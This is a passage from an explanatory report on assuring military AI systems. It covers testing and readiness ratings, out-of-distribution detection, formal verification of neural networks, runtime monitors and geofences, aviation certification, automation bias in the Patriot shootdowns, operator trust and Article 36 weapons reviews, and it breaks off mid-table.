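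More recent accounts describe fast adoption and slower progress on testing. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, finds that the Pentagon has been rapidly spending tens of billions of dollars on new technologies, and warns that this endangers lives without oversight and safeguards. Browne and Bailey mention a shared AI testing infrastructure and toolkits for responsible AI, both connected with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. That year Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that no binding standards governed how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and that certification procedures still came from those for conventional weapons. Lawyers who review new weapons depend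 on the evidence that this testing and certification produces.

### Readiness scores

The Defense Department has long rated new technology on a scale of Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. The scale suits hardware better than learned models. Browne and Bailey point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose that AI systems should also have to pass in five areas:

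- **Alignment:** the system keeps to its commanders' goals and rules, and experts have tried to make it break them.
- **Justified confidence:** tests in varied and difficult conditions support the claimed error rates.
- **Governance:** someone tracks versions, monitors performance in use and can order a new assessment.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data resemble the conditions of the mission.
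- **Human readiness:** operators have trained with the system and know its weaknesses.

Data readiness is probably the most useful addition here, because the rating depends on the mission as well as the machine. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone whose vision model has learned only from summer images. It would get a low rating for winter operations, even if it had passed every test in summer. A commander would learn of the gap before winter, and the developers would know which images to collect. A system trained mostly in simulation would get a moderate rating until it had performed well on real data.

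The proposal helps less with situations that nobody has thought of. Assessors can check for winter images only if someone has listed winter as a condition, and Browne and Bailey accept that no framework can guarantee performance in unforeseen conditions. They also leave the pass marks mostly undefined. For example, they ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable for a given mission but don't say how a commander should decide. They would let urgently needed systems into service with known shortfalls, though recording a shortfall is still better than assigning a level 7 that conceals it.

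### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If testers can't list every situation, the system might at least detect a new one and stop or call for help. Engineers can build such a warning in several ways.

The simplest is to use the network's own confidence. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts these into shares that add up to 1. With two classes and raw scores a and b, the share of the first is

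eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a picture of radiators gets a raw score of 4 for "person" and 1 for "vehicle", the share for "person" is 0.95. Scores of −4 and −7 would give the same share, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. The network can therefore assign very high confidence to a class even when the object resembles neither class.

Another method compares the network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the nearest match is too far away. This can detect a picture that is unlike the training pictures in every respect. But the network mistakes radiators for people because both activate much the same features, so the activity a radiator produces may be too close to the training activity to raise an alarm. Engineers can also train several networks from different random weights and treat disagreement between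 them as a warning, but the networks all learn from the same pictures and may make the same mistakes.

Like any alarm, a detector can also give mostly false warnings when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 pictures, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its warnings will be false. An operator would soon stop taking them seriously. Engineers can reduce the false warnings by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more unfamiliar pictures.

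The 95% figure is a test result and holds only for the kinds of unfamiliar pictures the engineers collected, so a detector that reliably flags snow and fog may still miss radiators.

Waymo's June update made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and Waymo also expanded the help that remote staff could give to cars that had entered one. Cars still entered closed lanes in October and November. The update does not slow a car that fails to detect the zone, and at freeway speed the car may be among the workers before remote staff can respond.

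The system also needs a safe way to respond to a correct warning. A robotaxi can pull over on a quiet street, but stopping is dangerous on a freeway, and CBS News mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Caution is easier for a drone that has not yet attacked, because it can often turn away. But it then misses its target, and an enemy who learns what triggers the warning can use it to keep the drone away.

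## Can safe behaviour be proved or enforced instead?

Test flights can cover only some of the situations a drone may meet. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely defined property for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Engineers can also add simple rules that override an unverified network when it is about to do something dangerous. Both methods require someone to define the danger in terms a computer can check.

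### A proof for a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, that computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂.

The function max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. It serves the same purpose as the curve σ in the digit network. Engineers call a unit that uses it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose y is a steering command and a negative value would turn the drone towards a wall. The engineers want to prove that y is at least 0 for every allowed input.

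A quick method is interval arithmetic, which carries the range of possible values through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the property. But y can never be −1. That would require h₁ to be 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and h₂ to be 1, which happens only if x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent.

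The engineers can get a proof by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Testing a million inputs would not have ruled out a negative value somewhere between them.

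### Why the cases multiply

The unit h₁ needed no split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative here. In a larger network, many units are on for some inputs and off for others, and each can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Clever methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably not for every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

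1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 if none is. One ReLU can therefore check one condition of a puzzle, and a further unit can check whether all the conditions hold together. Proving that the final output never reaches 1 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and an algorithm that did would also solve a huge class of other problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete too.

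### Collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

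Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, these would show only that the failure rate was below about 2 in a million for encounters like those simulated.

Katz and colleagues' program searches for an input that would violate the property. It starts with values that may break the formulas of some ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The researchers used the program to prove, for all 42 networks they checked, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four.

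The program also found violations. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the written property, even though the researchers knew the system well and every input had a clear physical meaning.

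### What the tools can prove now

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. An annual competition tests them on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, spending less than two minutes on each problem. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

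| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | Stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice fits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Same answer if the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
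| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer if pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Same answer if between one and all of the pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the photo classifier was already the largest network in the previous year's contest. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers, which use a newer design, are about 2,000 times smaller and still left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Their designers had simplified them to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. However, these designers also develop α,β-CROWN and had removed the easy problems from that set, so the tool's score of 123 out of 200 understates what it can do.

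Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These proofs are hard to assess because hardly any of the problems had known violations, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect or unsupported. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one such answer. Verification tools are complicated programs that can have bugs, and Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output each proof in a form that separate software can check.

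Many of the proofs about pictures also cover only a very narrow range of inputs. In the indoor test, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a drone shakes in flight.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Most of the picture problems have the same form. Take a photograph p that a person has labelled, and a small number ε. The property is that the network gives the right answer for every picture x in which no pixel differs from p by more than ε, or

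|xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

This is convenient because nobody has to define a truck. The person who labelled the photograph has already decided that it shows one, and the formula only describes pictures that look almost the same. But the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same truck taken a second later from another angle. The proof can also hold for a wrong classification. Engineers could quite possibly prove that the network classifies a picture of radiators as people, and that it still does so after any change in brightness of up to 1/255.

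An army would want a much broader property, such as "for every picture of a civilian, the answer is not 'fighter'". To check it, a tool would need a formula that separates pictures of civilians from all other pictures. Nobody has such a formula, which is partly why developers trained a network for this task. This problem hardly arises with ACAS Xu, because "directly ahead" is a range of angles.

Better mathematics would not fully solve this problem, because the image may not contain the information needed. Two men might look identical on the drone's camera even though one belongs to an armed group and the other is looking for his family.

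Researchers have partly got round the problem by letting a second network define the pictures. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces images of a road with a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The property to be proved is that another network, given the image, estimates a distance close to the one that went into the generator. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 8 of the 21 problems and refuted it in 12. Each proof covers a continuous range of whole scenes, which is an advance on proofs that cover only tiny pixel changes. But it covers only scenes the generator can produce, and a generator trained on pictures of intact streets may be unable to produce a ruined flat with several radiators in it.

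### Overriding the network

Engineers can prevent some accidents without proving anything about the network. A drone that uses the Simplex design, for example, has a learned controller, a simple backup controller whose behaviour engineers understand well, and a monitor that switches between them. The learned controller flies the drone as long as the backup could still take over safely. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the monitor always switches early enough and that the backup then keeps the drone safe.

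For a drone that approaches the edge of its permitted area, the check is a short formula. Let v be its speed, a its braking rate and T the time between two checks. The drone may cover a distance vT before the next check and then needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the monitor leaves the network in control only while the distance d to the edge satisfies

d > vT + v²/(2a).

At a top speed of 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the drone needs up to 42 metres to stop, 2 before the next check and 40 while braking. With that much room, it stops before the line whatever the network commands. But if a tailwind cuts the braking rate to 4, the drone needs 52 metres, so engineers have to use the worst values they expect and add a margin for errors in the measured position.

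A virtual boundary of this kind is called a geofence, and it fails if jamming stops the drone from determining its position. A time limit needs only a clock. If the drone must stop operating after ten minutes, it can't get further than 12 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever the network does. Limits on time and area may also serve as legal conditions for using a weapon.

The same formula allows a speed of only about 6.6 metres per second when a wall is 5 metres ahead, so a monitored drone would fly slowly through a narrow street and might be easier to shoot down. Engineers also have to choose a fallback action that is safe wherever the monitor may trigger it. A rotor drone can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, and an automatic landing could injure people below.

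The value of a monitor depends on what it has to measure:

| Hazard | What the monitor must know | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Operating for too long | The time | Strong |
| Leaving the permitted area | Position | Strong while positioning works |
| Hitting a wall | Distance and closing speed | Good if the sensor detects the wall |
| Entering a closed traffic lane | Whether signs or cones close the lane | Weak unless someone supplies the closures |
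| Attacking a civilian | Who the person is | Almost none |

A distance sensor can detect a wall without recognising it as a wall, so a simple monitor can prevent many collisions. Waymo's trouble on freeways is consistent with this. A car can easily obey a ban on all freeways because they are on its map, but closures are harder to avoid because they appear and move.

To prevent misidentification, the monitor would have to recognise people better than the network it supervises, and engineers who had such a recogniser would use it instead of the network. They can sometimes have the monitor check something a sensor can measure, such as height. A rule that forbids attacks on anything shorter than 3 metres would have saved the people near the radiators, but it would also stop the drone from attacking enemy soldiers on foot, and it would not protect a bus. An army can accept such a rule for a weapon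 meant for tanks, but not for one meant to find fighters.

### Learned components in aircraft

Civil aviation has strict safety rules and a long history of certifying software, so it is a good test of how much proof a regulator can demand. Developers of conventional aircraft software break each requirement down until they can trace it to particular lines of code. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that this may not work for learned models, because their behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through such requirements and can't be separated from the training data.

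EASA does not treat a mathematical proof of the whole network as the solution. It recommends that authorities ask developers for several kinds of evidence, including:

- the system's intended function, the limits of the conditions it is meant for, and what nobody should use it for;
- how they selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent those conditions;
- tests in normal, abnormal and rare conditions, with a link to the aircraft's safety assessment;
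- a realistic role for people, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover;
- monitoring in service for worse performance, changed data and unexpected behaviour.

The effort put into proving or enforcing safe behaviour should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

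Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025 EASA published detailed draft specifications for trustworthy AI for comment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. The agency's September 2026 list of documents does not include a second stage. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a further draft, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present.

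The industry's own standard is also unfinished. The engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the document, ED-324 or ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a process standard, which suggests it mainly covers how developers should work and what they should document. A company could follow the process carefully and still leave out a condition that matters.

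Developers also have to work out for themselves how to meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use, and that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an aircraft's operations into requirements for a network and its data.

Formal verification can supply part of the evidence where engineers can specify the behaviour they want. For the competition, the aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of their properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when the sensor readings shift, and others require it to stay within an expected range. Several tools solved all 62 problems, proving that the property held in 45 and finding violations in the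 other 17. The violations give engineers exact inputs to investigate before the software is used in flight.

The aviation industry also wants to use learned models for harder tasks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a runway looks like in fog either, but a runway has surveyed coordinates and standard markings. A monitor can compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with satellite navigation and alert the pilots if the two disagree. A monitor on a drone over a ruined street has no comparable record of which people below are civilians.

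## When should operators rely on a system they cannot see into?

No monitor can reliably stop a drone from attacking a civilian it has misidentified, so armies mostly leave that check to an operator. The operator can see the video and the network's output, but not how the network produced that output. Ideally the operator would have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as it is reliable in the case at hand.

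Operators can fail through over-reliance, accepting answers they should have doubted, or through disuse, rejecting answers they should have accepted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Users may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

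### Knowing which answers to doubt

Suppose that half of a drone's pictures are clear and half are dusty, and that the network and the operator classify these shares of them correctly:

| Who decides | Clear air | Dust | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| The operator alone | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| The network in clear air, the operator in dust | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Operators are right 75% of the time whether they accept every answer from the network, ignore every answer, or accept half of them at random. Telling them to trust the network more, or to trust it less, would therefore not improve their accuracy here, because they do better only if they know which answers to doubt.

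Dust is an easy cue because the operator can see it, but an opaque system hides less obvious cues. If the drone followed a written rule that anything warm and upright is a person, an operator who knew the rule would be careful around heated buildings. A human observer might sound unsure or mention that the figures had not moved. The network gives the radiators a score of 0.95, which it might also give real people, so the operator can learn about this weakness only from earlier mistakes.

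Operators of a good system see few mistakes they can learn from, and people become less watchful when mistakes are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

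The crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew could not easily ask anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

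The IFF check was also less independent than it seemed. Patriot's software classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew got no reply, they were largely repeating a check the software had already taken into account. The remaining criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

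The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the missing codes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Commanders then tried to make sure that a person took a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews. In the second case, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The safeguard depended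 on his knowing that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, but he did not know, or had forgotten, and a launcher fired at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

Patriot was nevertheless effective against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The rate per engagement was much higher. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. A crew looking at a missile symbol needed to know the rate per engagement,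 or better still the rate for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles. American units engaged only one such target, and it was the Tornado.

A general who asked for Hawley's help described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but Hawley found that the operators' training never covered this. The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War.

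People programmed Patriot's classification criteria, and an engineer could read them, but the crew saw only a symbol on a screen. A system can be opaque to its operators without any machine learning. But machine learning makes errors harder to fix. The British inquiry could identify Patriot's criteria as too broad and say that programmers should have matched them to Iraq's weapons. Instructors could have warned crews that a descending aircraft without IFF looks like a missile to the system. The network that confuses radiators with people has no list of criteria to tighten, and instructors may not know what to warn its operators about.

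After the second shootdown, over-reliance on Patriot gave way to near disuse. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, banned the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and that it was lucky no more came. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet as of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

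### Experiments on reliance

The Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system, but people may over-rely on machines even without such training. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

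Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Short courses, like the brief training that Ukrainian soldiers get in a drone's autonomous functions, might therefore teach people enough to feel confident but too little to recognise a system's limits. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so the pattern may have other causes.

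Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample. The cadets' reliance was better calibrated. The researchers had thought cadets might over-rely more than the public, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly and may know little about AI.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about officers in combat. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The public had answered about two or more years earlier, and AI became much more familiar in between, which may explain part of the difference. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets' training caused it. Patriot's crews also had military training, and it taught them to rely too much on the system.

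Showing an explanation beside each answer may not help users spot the wrong ones. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, civilians judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the example with the dust, this would move an operator closer to accepting everything, which is no better than accepting nothing. Other kinds of explanation might do better, particularly with experts who have time to check them.

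### Does trust require understanding?

DARPA's explainable-AI programme linked trust to understanding, and many people assume that trust requires it. They have good reason to, since someone who knows why a system works can judge whether it will still work in a new place.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, replies that people have always trusted others without seeing into their minds. Soldiers rely on comrades, and on dogs that may disobey them. An owner often trusts a dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. The owner has lived with the dog and can sense when something is wrong. Wood argues that pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feeling for their machines.

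He also distinguishes between trusting someone to be capable, reliable, sincere and ethical, following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. An opaque weapon that has worked in many test conditions could earn trust as capable and reliable. If it also held back whenever a target was unclear, people might loosely call it ethical. Another weapon might hit more targets but ignore nearby civilians. A single score for trustworthiness would hide this difference, which is what a commander most needs to know.

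Wood therefore proposes treating operators as handlers. A handler would work with the system while developers were still training it, learn what data they used, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide when conditions were safe enough to use it. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and would have a say in any retraining. Wood also wants handlers to answer for the results, though whether they would be legally liable is a separate question. He thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security.

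### How far a drone resembles a dog

The comparison with human colleagues is weaker than it looks, because none of what a soldier knows about human minds in general carries over to a neural network. A soldier cannot read a comrade's mind but knows that people get tired and frightened and see badly in the dark. The soldier also knows that someone who can recognise a fighter across a street will not normally mistake a row of radiators for a family. A soldier can also ask a comrade "are you sure?" and learn something from any hesitation.

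Dogs are stranger than people, but they too make mistakes for reasons a handler understands, such as fear or excitement, and they often show signs of these beforehand. Wood accepts that AI fails differently, for instance from jamming, programming errors or poisoned training data. A handler can still learn something about how it tends to behave by watching it. If the network is wrong once in 100 pictures, a handler who watches it process 500 will see about five mistakes, perhaps enough to notice that several involved heated rooms. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one mistake in 500 pictures is only about 5%. Simply spending time with a system therefore teaches handlers least when the system is most reliable, and it may encourage over-reliance. Patriot crews practised with their system regularly, but mostly in routine drills.

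The best answer is Wood's suggestion that handlers try to break the system, because this produces mistakes faster than normal use. Hawley likewise recommends training crews on hard cases, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely. Handlers would also know which environments were new to the system, and could hold it back there even if they could not guess how it would fail.

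This experience becomes less useful when developers retrain the model, which they may do every few weeks. An update can change a drone's behaviour all at once, whereas a dog's habits change gradually. A handler's feeling that the drone can cope with smoke may therefore be based on a version no longer in use. Developers could let handlers test each new version against the tricks that fooled the old one, though a Ukrainian company may not have time for this.

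Thousands of drones may also carry the same network and the same fault, whereas a badly trained dog endangers the people near it. Wood recognises this and wants closer human supervision for drones than dogs need. But a shortage of trained people is one reason for giving drones autonomy, and a handler who takes part in months of development is expensive. The arrangement seems realistic for a small unit that keeps one stable, costly system for years, but much less so for cheap drones that soldiers receive by the thousand and lose on their first flight.

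Soldiers may also become too attached to robots. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue one, even though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests that handlers could train with a program that is then loaded into replaceable machines, so that they would not have to mourn a lost machine.

### Approval under time pressure

Even a well-trained handler needs time to judge each case, and armies often buy decision-support systems to save time. Kahn and colleagues describe the American Maven system, which uses computer vision and other data to help identify targets. With Maven, an army corps needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 probably passed on data without judging targets, but some might have noticed a mistake.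 In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, reports that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the outlet asks at what point exhausted analysts begin approving them without really checking. At 12,000 a week, the system would identify one asset about every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst on duty would have less time for each asset than the Patriot crew had, while ten analysts sharing the work would have about eight minutes per asset. Ukraine also lacks the munitions to attack everything it finds, so analysts can check most closely the assets it means to strike.

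The US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission raised the same concern in September 2026. Its notice for a hearing on the 16th, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the five witnesses, who came from human-rights groups, policy institutes and a university, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The warning is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how carefully people check targets in practice. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on strikes against people flagged by Lavender, a system for finding suspected combatants in Gaza, but Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably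 wrong.

Wood and Rebera treat practical judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on doubtful cases. But a person or program must first identify those cases. If the software sorts its suggestions by confidence, it will mark the radiators, with their score of 0.95, for quick approval. It would be safer to sort by consequences and spend the most time checking strikes near homes, whatever the network's score.

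Armies could also test whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Reviewers who approve 99% of suggestions may be careless, or the system may be right 99% of the time. In an exercise, an army could plant known mistakes among the suggestions and count how many the reviewers reject, much as airports add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to test screeners. If reviewers missed most of the mistakes when given 50 seconds per target but caught them when given five minutes, commanders could work out how many targets a day their staff can check properly.

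## How can a weapons review assess behaviour that was learned?

Lawyers may have to decide whether an army can have a weapon long before an operator has to check a target with it. States developed the weapons review for bullets, mines and rockets, whose effects follow from a physical design that changes little after production. A drone's effects also depend on what its network has learned. Lawyers cannot determine this from a design drawing, and each update may change it.

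### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds the more than 170 parties to the treaty, including Britain, Australia, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state needs such reviews, because a state could not otherwise know whether its weapons comply with the rules that do bind it.

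The treaty leaves the procedure to each state and doesn't require anyone to publish the result. A typical review goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers establish what the weapon is for, including its targets, its users and the places where they would use it. They assess its normal, expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon.
2. They check whether a treaty bans the whole type, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers.
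3. They check the general prohibitions, mainly on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.
4. They compare the manufacturer's description with test evidence, such as measurements of accuracy or of the wounds a bullet causes.
5. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a minimum distance from houses.

Approving a weapon does not make every later attack with it lawful. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it, because the soldier chooses the target and whether that choice is lawful is a separate question. If a drone selects the target, part of that choice is already built into the weapon the lawyers are reviewing.

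### The rockets that hit Zagreb

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The best-known court case on this point concerns the M-87 Orkan, an unguided Yugoslav rocket. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkans at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away, killing seven people and wounding more than 200. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted their leader, Milan Martić, in 2007.

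The judges relied on the Orkan rocket's physical properties. Each rocket scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction, so it could land anywhere in a circle of about 314 hectares. If every point in the circle were equally likely to be hit, the bomblets would cover a chosen building less than 1% of the time, so anyone who aimed an Orkan at a barracks in Zagreb was in effect firing at the whole district.

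However, the judges tied their finding to the range in this case. The rocket's error shrinks at shorter distances, and an Orkan fired at tanks on an empty plain might hit little else. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the case shows that the rocket was indiscriminate by nature or that Martić's forces used it indiscriminately. A reviewer might well have approved the rocket on condition that it not be fired at cities.

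### Accuracy that depends on the place

The reviewer of an Orkan can calculate where it will be dangerous from its dispersion and range. A learned recogniser has no comparable physical description, so the reviewer gets a table of error rates. Suppose a drone flags 95% of the fighters it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians, and that these rates hold everywhere:

| Place | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of people flagged |
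|---|---|---|---|---|---|
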